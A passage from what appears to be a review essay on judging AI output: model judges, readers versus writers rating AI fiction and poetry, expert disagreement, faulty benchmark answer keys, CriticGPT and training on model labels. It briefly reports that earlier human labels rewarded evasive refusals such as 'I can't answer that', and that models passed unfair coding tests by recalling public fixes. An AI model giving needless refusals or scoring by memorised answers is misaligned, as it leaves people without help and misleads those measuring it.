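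Showing model judges examples of expert verdicts has had mixed results. In the legal study, the examples brought two judges much closer to each other, but only one moved closer to the expert, and their agreement remained low. Examples worked much better in *LitReview Arena*, where Zhao and colleagues showed their judge earlier comparisons of reviews with a similar structure or topic, along with the experts' verdicts and research suggestions from human reviews. The rank correlation for overall usefulness rose from 0.467 to 0.792 for Qwen3 and from 0.81 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 0.64 to 0.67 for Llama 4 Maverick. Relevant examples helped more than the same number of randomly chosen ones, which raised Qwen3's correlation to 0.634.

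Qwen3's main error had been to rank human reviews far too low, so the examples may mostly have taught it to rank human writing higher. That would correct the ranking without making it better at assessing a review's content. The gain on research suggestions, from 0.43 to 0.84, may have the same explanation, because the added suggestions all came from human reviews.

Training a judge on human ratings is more expensive and has not reliably worked better. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to judge health advice in Indian languages. Before training, the models gave nearly every answer a similar score. Afterwards they used as wide a range of scores as people did, but their average correlation with people's scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. The best judge, whose prompt also included human-rated examples, reached 0.18. A developer who checked only the spread of scores would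 have wrongly concluded that the judge now graded like a person.

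## AI fiction judged by general readers and by trained writers

A lawyer or a psychologist can often point to what is wrong with an answer that a layperson accepted, but it is harder to say what a reader has got wrong by preferring a story that novelists find trite. Studies of AI fiction and poetry have still found that general readers and trained ones judge it differently. In the largest study of fiction, trained writers preferred human work much more than general readers did, but they preferred the model's work once it had been trained on the books of the author it was imitating.

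### Fourteen tests for a short story

In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues tried to make expert judgement of fiction more systematic. They started from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which score people's ideas for fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Eight writers and teachers of writing suggested how to look for these qualities in a story. The result was 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the story avoids clichés and whether it has a meaning beneath the surface.

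Ten other experts, including professors of creative writing and literary agents, applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve had appeared in *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of those twelve plots, and the researchers had them expand their drafts until they were roughly as long as the originals. Three experts judged each story without being told who had written it.

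The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%. The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests (an average kappa of 0.41), but more closely on how many tests a story passed (a correlation of 0.69).

An expert took about half an hour to assess each story, so the researchers also had the three models apply the tests. The models' average kappa with the expert majority was between −0.01 and 0.04, which means almost no agreement beyond chance. In the same year, GPT-4 agreed with people on general chat responses as often as people agreed with each other.

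The human stories did much better than the AI stories, but the comparison favoured the human stories because the editors of a very selective magazine had chosen them. The tests also reflect a particular taste. *Art or Artifice?* acknowledges that its panel had a background in "highbrow" literary fiction, and that the test for originality of form may underrate a story that works well within a traditional form. The study had no general readers as judges. Its experts correctly attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to AI, so prejudice against AI may have lowered some scores.

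### Imitations of fifty authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the judgements of general readers and trained writers. They hired 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each passage, the writers received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works, excluding the original passages on which the task was based.

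The same 28 writers then acted as expert raters, but never rated their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates from Prolific. Each rater saw one human and one AI passage, without labels, and chose the better written one. In separate comparisons, they also saw the author's original passage and chose which of the two was closer to its style.

The paper reports the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, and a value of 1 means no difference. Here the first set is the odds of choosing the AI passage and the second is the odds of choosing the human one. Since every rater had to choose one or the other, the second is simply the first turned upside down. If *p* is the share of choices that went to the AI, then

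odds ratio = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] ÷ [(1 − *p*)/*p*] = [*p*/(1 − *p*)]²

Squaring the odds makes preferences look stronger than they were. An odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to odds of about 2.9 to 1, so the AI passage won 74% of the time. Reading 8.16 as ordinary odds would give 89%. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe ratios of 0.16 and 0.13 as "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human writing, but the writers chose the human passages only about 2.5 to 2.8 times as often as the AI ones.

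In this table, the percentages for ordinary prompting are calculated from the odds ratios:

| Raters | Question | Ordinary prompting: odds ratio (AI's share) | After fine-tuning: odds ratio (AI's share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Trained writers | Style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

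With ordinary prompting, the two groups disagreed about which passages were better written. A developer who asked only general readers would have concluded that the models already wrote slightly better than trained writers. Fine-tuning raised the AI's share of the votes on quality by 31 percentage points among the writers but by only 13 among general readers, so by the writers' standard, general readers understated the improvement.

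The writers seem to have objected to specific habits of prose. A commercial AI detector identified 97% of the passages from ordinary prompting as machine-written, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, the more machine-like a passage scored on the detector, the less often the writers chose it, while general readers did not mind. Clichés accounted for only about 16% of this effect before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards.

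The experts modestly preferred the fine-tuned models' writing on quality. They made 270 judgements of only 30 AI passages, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI's share runs from about 52% to 63%. The fine-tuned models also won more than half the quality votes for 28 of the 30 authors, but that count combines the experts with general readers, who outnumbered them seven to one on every pair.

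The comparison was also unusual because the human writers imitated another author's voice from 20 excerpts, while the model had trained on all of that author's books. A writer who does worse at imitation might still write a better original story. Readers can judge the sentences in a 450-word passage, but not whether a plot holds together.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) appear to report the same experiment with 131 of the lay judges, so their paper is not an independent replication. They report that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was given ordinary prompts, and AI writing in 62% after the AI was fine-tuned. These higher figures probably come from counting the majority verdict on each pair, since 82.7% is 124 of the 150 pairs and 62% is 56 of the 90.

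No one seems to have replicated the study with 2026 models. The closest thing to a replication is a New York Times quiz from March 2026, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite as independent support. More than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and by AI, and 54% preferred the AI's. That is much lower than the study's 70%, and people who choose to take a quiz about AI writing may not be typical readers.

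### Poems that readers found easier to like

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh published a study of poems by ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky. They took five poems by each poet and had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, write five more "in the style of" that poet. They used the first five it produced, without selecting for quality.

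In the first experiment, according to Springer Nature's press release *Artificial Intelligence*, 1,634 people tried to tell one poet's real poems from imitations. They did slightly worse than chance. In the second, another 696 people rated ten of the hundred poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who were told nothing about who wrote the poems rated ChatGPT's higher than the real ones. But according to Nature Asia's press summary, people told that a poem was by AI rated it lower on 13 qualities than people told it was by a human, regardless of who wrote it.

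In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis found almost no original thoughts or phrases in the poems. ChatGPT wrote four-line rhyming stanzas whether it was imitating Whitman or Plath. Davis devised a simple rule based on stanza and rhyme that correctly identifies about 88% of both the real poems and the imitations. One imitation of Chaucer copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and one of Emily Dickinson began with an entire stanza she had written.

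Davis also notes that 90.4% of the participants read poetry a few times a year at most, and that two-thirds did not know their assigned poet at all. He suspects that Kipling or Robert Frost would have done better with them than T. S. Eliot. The second experiment also used only ten poems, which is a small sample no matter how many people rated them.

Yet Davis accepts the researchers' main explanation for the ratings, that ChatGPT's poems were easier to understand. He thinks it is close to an objective truth that the real Whitman poem he discusses is better than its imitation, but says that preferring the cheerful, shallow imitation "may be perfectly reasonable". A poetry professor quoted in the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* suggests that the preference may just be a matter of taste.

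Taste is only part of the explanation, though. Participants in the first experiment were more likely to say that a human poem "doesn't make sense", and Porter and Machery think that some mistook its difficulty for a machine's incoherence. A reader who made that mistake about an Eliot poem might like it more after an explanation, while a reader who understood it could still reasonably prefer a simpler poem. Both might give the poem the same low rating, so the rating alone can't distinguish misunderstanding from taste.

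### Evidence or authority

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a way to decide what such ratings are good for. He distinguishes three reasons that a developer might have for following a rater's judgement:

- Extension: the rater stands in for the developer and should answer as the developer would. If the two disagree, the developer can simply overrule the rater.
- Evidence: the rater knows something that the developer does not. This can be a fact, such as the right dose of a drug, or what a community likes or finds offensive.
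- Authority: the rater's choice counts because of who the rater is, as part of a group that represents the public. The developer then has a reason to follow the group's decision even if there is no correct answer.

How much disagreement among raters matters depends on why their ratings were collected. With ordinary prompting, the general readers in the fiction study had a kappa of only 0.08 on quality, while the writers reached 0.41. If the aim is to measure literary quality, 0.08 is alarming, because one reader's vote barely helps predict another's on the same pair. But Coyne argues that if the aim is to learn what the public likes, or to let the public decide, developers should not expect raters to agree or use agreement to check their work. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected the low agreement among general readers and attributed it to diverse tastes.

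Coyne thinks a lone annotator has no authority, and that a group gains it only if it is random or representative and the developer has agreed to be bound by its decisions. The Prolific readers were native-born British and American graduates with a perfect record on the site. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe such readers as generally representative of people who buy books, but they are not the random sample of the public that Coyne has in mind.

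Coyne gives raters authority only over matters such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy, not over style. He argues that a company has a legitimate interest in how its own product writes, so it may decide on tone itself, perhaps with evidence about what its customers want. On this view, a reader can be the final judge of what they enjoy and still have no right to decide what the model writes for everyone else.

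### The reader as the audience

General readers' judgments matter because most fiction is written for them. An expert who calls a story bad gives readers a reason to want something else from it, but doesn't show that they didn't enjoy it. Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to know whether AI writing could compete with the books it was trained on, which matters in copyright cases. General readers are better evidence on that question than novelists because their purchases make up most of the market.

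*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) studies people who use chatbots to generate stories for themselves. The most striking group, the "infinite story demanders", ask for variations on the same or similar stories over long periods. Because they make these stories for their own reading, a professor's opinion would give them little reason to change them.

However, the studies mostly did not ask raters which text they enjoyed more. In the fiction study, raters chose the passage that was "better written overall". Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges explained their choices by flow, clarity and emotional effect, often saying that a passage was "easier to follow". The experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, so the two groups may have interpreted the question differently. Some qualities, such as originality, also depend on facts that a reader may not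 know. A person who has never read Dickinson could mistakenly praise ChatGPT for the originality of a stanza that it had copied from her.

Even enjoyment depends on what readers believe about the author, since readers gave poems lower ratings when they were labelled as AI. Blind tests remove that influence, which makes them fairer to the text but less like choosing a book in a shop. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether their readers' preference would survive disclosure, or whether low prices would attract buyers even if it did not.

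### Whether exposure and training change the preference

A preference formed on one short passage may not last. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* read many machine-written stories and began to notice recurring phrases, such as "inky sky". One said that these quirks become more noticeable over time. A general reader who sees a single passage has no chance to get tired of them. But some people keep asking a chatbot for nearly the same story, which suggests that some readers like repetition.

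Training might also change taste. The trained writers agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, which could be because they had learned to see qualities that others miss or because their teachers had taught them all to like the same things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the literary critic Mark McGurl's account of how American writing programmes moved from "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "find your voice" in the following decades, so writers who trained in an earlier period might have chosen differently.

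The evidence from poetry is no clearer. Porter and Machery found that participants with more experience of poetry were no better at recognising the poems written by humans, though few had much experience. Davis also recalls an experiment, described in 1929, in which the critic I. A. Richards gave his students 13 poems without the poets' names. Some praised verse by Alfred Noyes that George Orwell later called "completely spurious bombast", while a sonnet by John Donne, whose reputation was then at its height, was poorly received. Evidently, a literary education did not ensure that students recognised what critics admired, and part of the usual admiration for Donne may have depended on his name.

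None of these studies followed the same readers over time, so they cannot show whether training changed the writers' taste or whether people with that taste are more likely to apply to writing programmes. A direct test would have readers make blind choices before and after a writing course or a month of reading AI fiction, with a comparison group that did neither.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the trained writers after telling them they had preferred AI passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to see the value of writing in the process and intention behind it instead of the quality of the text. If those writers are right, a blind comparison leaves out part of what makes writing valuable, even when the judges are experts.

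Coyne advises splitting a rating task into separate questions and choosing the raters for each. For fiction, a developer could ask general readers which passage they would keep reading, and ask trained writers which one relies on clichés or borrowed lines.

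## Errors and disagreement among experts

A trained writer can dislike a story that other people enjoy without being mistaken about anything. On questions of fact or usefulness, though, most of the earlier comparisons treated an expert's verdict or an expert-written answer key as correct. Experts also make mistakes and disagree with one another, so a cheap label that contradicts theirs may be right.

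### Research proposals before and after anyone tried them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one proposal each for a project on better ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or factual errors. For each human proposal, a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic. It had generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the rest. A model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style. In a small test, experts trying to tell the rewritten AI and human proposals apart were right only half the time.

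Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them, spending an average of 32 minutes on each review. They gave the AI proposals 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The two sets of proposals did not differ significantly in feasibility or overall quality. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found a proposal (0.85) but barely with how feasible they thought it was (0.10), so an exciting proposal could score well even if reviewers doubted its feasibility.

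The reviewers also agreed very little. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each proposal into two groups and checked whether the groups put the same proposals in the top and bottom quarters. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, reviewers for the NeurIPS conference in 2021 reached 66.0% and those for ICLR in 2024 reached 71.9%, but those reviewers were reading finished papers with results. The best of the five model judges that Si and colleagues tried did no better than the human reviewers, matching their average scores 53.3% of the time.

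In a follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 other researchers carry out 19 of the human proposals and 24 of the AI ones. They assigned the proposals at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, ran the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers, again without knowing where the ideas came from, then scored the results. These are the average scores for the same 43 ideas before and after:

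| Score out of 10 | Human, before | AI, before | Human, after | AI, after | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 | +0.87 → −0.17 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 | +1.25 → −0.59 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 | +1.17 → −0.66 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 | +0.79 → −0.56 |

The AI ideas initially scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores then fell significantly more on all four. It is less clear that the human ideas ended up better. Their final lead is significant on most measures if each review counts separately, but not if each project counts once. The second method is safer because several reviews of one project are not independent evidence about human and AI ideas in general.

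Experts had therefore produced an apparent gain themselves by judging plans instead of results. Their comments suggest how this happened. Many of the first reviewers assumed the method would work or said everything depended on whether it did, and one called the outcome "pretty hard to predict". The later reviewers could see that a method had barely beaten a simple alternative or needed a lot of computing power. They also noticed missing comparisons that the first reviewers had mostly overlooked.

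A change to some of the experiments may have contributed to the drop in the AI ideas' scores. Six of the AI proposals included studies with human raters, which had impressed at least one reviewer, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. When Si and colleagues excluded these six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

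Luck probably explains part of the fall in the AI proposals' lead in expected effectiveness. Across the whole first study, the AI proposals had averaged about 5.5 and the human ones 5.1, a gap of about 0.4 points. Among the proposals that researchers happened to carry out, the averages were 6.0 and 4.8, a gap of 1.2. When reviewers agree so little, unusually high scores are partly luck and tend to drop when someone else rates the same idea. This could explain up to 0.8 of the 1.8 points by which the lead shrank, but not all of it, since even the smaller lead in the full study turned into a deficit.

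The human authors also did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can propose. The reviewers' difficulty in predicting results is less likely to have changed.

### Wrong answers in expert-written benchmarks

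A benchmark with known answers seems to avoid these problems, because nobody has to form an opinion of each output. But someone has to write the answers. Audits of three prominent benchmarks found faults in many of them:

| Benchmark | Items audited | How the auditors chose them | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 321 of 2,500 | All text-only questions in chemistry and biology | About 29% |
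| FrontierMath | All 350 | The whole benchmark | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | Problems that a strong model often failed | At least 59.4% |

The percentages are not comparable, because the auditors chose their items differently and counted different things as faults.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of questions at the frontier of human knowledge, written by specialists. FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions with one of its AI tools for searching scientific literature and a group of independent experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

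Scale AI, one of the exam's developers, later ran its own audit and estimated an error rate of 18%. On the same health-related questions, the figure rose to 25% when one expert's dissent was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the difference between the two audits may therefore come from how many experts had to object before a question was counted.

According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. Ríos also blames the way the developers selected questions. They wanted questions that the leading models got wrong, but a model also appears to fail when its answer is right and the answer key is wrong.

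Keeping only the questions that models fail can turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers in the key, and that the models solve 90% of the other 950. The developers keep the 95 sound questions that the models failed. They also keep all 50 faulty ones, if the models never give the same wrong answer as the key. The final set then has 145 questions, of which 34% are faulty, compared with 5% of those submitted.

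FrontierMath consists of original problems written by mathematicians, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. In May 2026 Epoch AI, which runs it, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but planned a thorough human review before changing any scores. In June it reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) that it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The error rate was no higher in the most difficult tier, where 19 of 50 problems were faulty. Human reviewers had earlier estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

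SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. A fix counts as correct if it passes the tests that programmers wrote for the original repair. The developers knew that some of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 they had three expert engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what this screening missed. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers examine each one. Another team checked every objection.

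The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required an unimportant detail. One required a new function to be named "get_annotation", a name that was not in the instructions, so a program that used a different name for the same function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the instructions.

Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that could not solve them would score at most about 84%. When OpenAI published the audit, the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so much of the apparent slowdown may have been due to the faulty problems. But models could sometimes pass an unfair test by remembering the original repair, which was public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible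 to solve from the instructions.

OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 had struggled with, so its review was better suited to finding tests that reject correct programs than tests that accept wrong ones. It recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious problems in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks as well.

Wrong answer keys usually make good models look worse. If a share *e* of the keys is wrong, and models never match a wrong key by chance, a model that answers a share *p* of the questions correctly will score *p*·(1 − *e*). With 29% wrong keys, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 64%, and one that is right 30% of the time scores 21%. The models are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 43. This is roughly what happened with FrontierMath, where Digital Applied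 reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings mostly unchanged.

By the same formula, a real gain of ten points would appear as seven. Faulty answer keys can therefore understate an improvement, but they alone can hardly explain why the ChatGPT imitators made no progress on several tests. Memorised answers are a greater danger to rankings, because one developer's model may have seen more of them than another's.

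### How often experts agree on professional work

Much professional work has no answer key, so evaluators have to ask other professionals to judge it. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. The task writers had 14 years of experience on average, and a typical task took an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared work by models with work by people, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour.

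Two experts who compared the same pieces of work agreed 70.8% of the time. An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. These figures give partial credit for ties. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as

agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

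Two graders guessing at random would reach 50% agreement if they never declared a tie, and about 56% if they chose each of the three verdicts equally often. The experts' 70.8% agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.34 to 0.42.

Some of the disagreement may not involve a mistake. The experts considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, so two competent accountants could rank the two models' spreadsheets differently because one cared more about presentation.

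### The agreement ceiling

If experts are sometimes wrong, even a perfect judge will sometimes disagree with them. How often depends on how accurate they are, and their agreement with one another gives a clue. The formula used above for two model judges with independent errors, agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)², applies equally to two experts who are each right with probability *a*. If they agree on a share *A* of two-way choices and do better than guessing, then

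*a* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2

With agreement of 71%, an expert's accuracy, *a*, is (1 + √0.42)/2, or about 82%. A perfect judge would match an expert only when the expert was right, about 82% of the time, so it could not meet a developer's requirement of 90% agreement with a single expert.

The same reasoning gives an estimate of the automatic grader's accuracy. A grader that is right with probability *b* agrees with an expert with probability *a*·*b* + (1 − *a*)·(1 − *b*). If that comes to 66% and *a* is 82%, then *b* is about 75%. The grader would be wrong on about a quarter of the comparisons, against 18% for an expert. The estimate is rough because it ignores GDPval's ties and assumes that the grader's errors are independent of the experts' errors.

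A judge can also agree with experts more often than the experts agree with one another without sharing any of their errors. In the small study of AI research reports, the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time, which implies a ceiling of 70% on such a judge's agreement with them. GPT-5.5 came close, agreeing with them 68% of the time.

But 82% is an optimistic estimate, because the formula assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. If experts were instead always right about 42% of the comparisons and guessed at random on the other 58%, they would agree on all of the easy ones and half of the hard ones, which is again 71%. Yet each expert would be right, and so match a perfect judge, only 71% of the time. Shared errors would lower that figure further. The reviewers of research proposals may have had such an error, since many of them gave untested methods the benefit of the doubt.

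The agreement rate alone cannot distinguish these cases. For that, evaluators need some comparisons whose right answer they can establish in another way.

### Bugs that reviewers missed

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and record what they had done. Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took about 50 minutes per program.

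Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code, found substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, even though the procedure should have disadvantaged the models. The contractors who inserted the bugs could consult a model critic and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews, and then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. They add that some people could surely have outperformed the models. However, the contractors were representative of the experienced ones who labelled data for ChatGPT, so the same weaknesses could affect training data.

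The researchers tested CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings.

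This comparison overstates how much the critic helped, because the 24% comes only from answers that it had singled out. If it had singled out a quarter of the answers, for example, 24% of those would be 6% of the total. Reviewers may also have accepted some false criticisms. CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs and trivial faults much more often than people did, and raters in other studies changed their minds when a model gave them plausible reasons.

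People who edited CriticGPT's list caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false claims, a combination that neither the model nor people working alone matched. The models are now obsolete, but auditors still divide the work this way. In the FrontierMath review, software flagged possible errors and people made the final decisions.

### Panels, time, adjudication and outcomes

The usual remedy for disagreement is a panel. If each expert is right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 92% of the time and a majority of five about 96%. In the other case, where experts know the answer to 42% of the comparisons and guess at random on the rest, a panel of any size is right only 71% of the time. Two to four people reviewed each of the research proposals, and averaging their scores also could not show how the experiments would turn out.

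Giving experts more time should reduce errors caused by haste, which seems to have been the problem with Humanity's Last Exam. None of these studies gave the same experts different amounts of time, so they do not measure how much extra time helps. The contractors who reviewed code still missed many bugs in 50 minutes, and GDPval's experts often disagreed after more than an hour. More time does little to help a reviewer who does not know the library the code uses, or to resolve a disagreement between two reviewers who want different things from a spreadsheet.

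Adjudication, in which someone examines and decides each disagreement, uses expert time more selectively than a larger panel. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified worked this way, since one engineer's objection was enough to trigger a second check. This suits errors that are hard to notice but easy to confirm once pointed out. A simple majority vote could discard the objection of the one engineer who had noticed that a test required an unmentioned name. Adjudication still misses any error that everyone overlooks, because adjudicators review only the problems that somebody raises.

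Checking outcomes avoids some of these limits. In the research study, nobody had to guess whether a method worked once another researcher had tried it. But the final scores were still opinions, and they depended partly on how well each researcher had carried out the idea. Outcomes can also mislead if the test is bad, as happened with the rejected programs in SWE-bench Verified.

The main obstacle is cost. Si and colleagues paid $25 per review, or a little under $60 for the average proposal. Carrying out a proposal and reviewing the result cost about $2,900 in fees, roughly fifty times as much, plus computing costs. Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the results of past projects to predict which new ideas will work. Its predictions would again be cheap labels, and someone would still have to carry out a sample of the ideas to check the predictions.

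## Cases in which cheap feedback held up

Developers will go on using cheap labels because checking outcomes costs so much. In several studies, the gains from those labels survived a further check. The best-known early studies relied on crowd workers and other general raters for this check, and these raters might have missed the same errors as the labelers. Later studies used much stricter checks, with physicians, machine-learning researchers or questions with known answers.

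### Training on a model's labels instead of people's

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an Anthropic chatbot to avoid harmful answers without any human labels of harm. They started with a chatbot trained only to be helpful, so it would help a user break into a neighbour's wifi. It criticised and rewrote its own answers according to 16 written principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten answers. This model wrote pairs of answers to harmful requests, and a model judge chose the less harmful answer in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these 182,831 choices and 135,296 human choices about helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

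To check whether models could make such choices, the researchers wrote 438 pairs of answers and decided which answer in each pair was better. When the largest models reasoned step by step, they were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human choices. Crowd workers then compared the finished chatbots and found the one trained on the model's labels significantly more harmless than one trained on human labels.

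The instructions to workers partly explain that result. When Anthropic collected its original human labels, it asked workers only to choose the more harmless answer, which rewarded evasions such as "I can't answer that". For the new comparison, it told workers to prefer an answer that explained its objections if both were equally harmless. The chatbot trained on human labels was therefore tested against a different standard from the one it had learned. The experiment shows that a short list of principles can replace a large collection of labels, but not that models judge harm better than people do. No subject experts checked the answers, and a crowd worker who can recognise an insult may not know whether an answer about a toxin contains a useful detail.

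At Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a cleaner comparison. They trained the same small model on the same tasks, once with human labels and once with labels from a larger model, PaLM 2 L. Human evaluators then ranked the outputs without ties:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
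| Model labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

Lee and colleagues found that labels from a model worked as well as human labels on two tasks, and estimated that they cost less than a tenth as much. On a third task, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after training on model labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before training on either.

Both studies took their human labels of harm from Anthropic's earlier data collection, so they are not independent evidence that model labels of harm are better. But a preference for fuller answers can't explain Google's result, because evaluators there rated each answer separately as harmless or harmful, and an evasive reply would have counted as harmless.

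Even poor labels were useful. On summaries, PaLM 2 L matched people's choices 78.0% of the time, and the smallest version of PaLM 2 matched them only 62.7% of the time. The model trained on the small version's labels still beat the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% for the model trained on PaLM 2 L's labels. Many of the small labeller's errors were probably random and averaged out. The researchers also averaged two judgments of each pair, one for each order of the answers, to limit order effects.

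In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two models that differed only in how well their labels matched people's choices, and evaluators significantly preferred the one with the better labels. This isolates the effect of label quality, but the experiment compared only two models. They also say that PaLM 2 L's 78% agreement with human raters compares favourably with the 73–77% agreement between people. But they calculated the 78% only on pairs where the human rater had been confident, which are probably easier.

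This study measured which outputs evaluators preferred. Both kinds of training made outputs longer, and evaluators can prefer an output for its length alone. After the researchers corrected for length, both trained models still beat the starting model. Lee and colleagues also read some of the summaries. The model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age, where the model trained on cheap labels did not. However, when annotators scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the two models' scores did not differ significantly. Cheap labels may have done well here because a rater can check a summary of a short Reddit post by reading the post. The paper recommends that trained experts remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

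### Written instructions and search engines

Raters also have most of what they need in front of them when they classify text. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers the same written instructions for sorting tweets and news articles, for example by whether a tweet was about content moderation and whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution. The researchers trained political science students to produce the reference labels.

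ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd's on average. Each label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the crowd's price. The crowd workers all had Amazon's "Master" status, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

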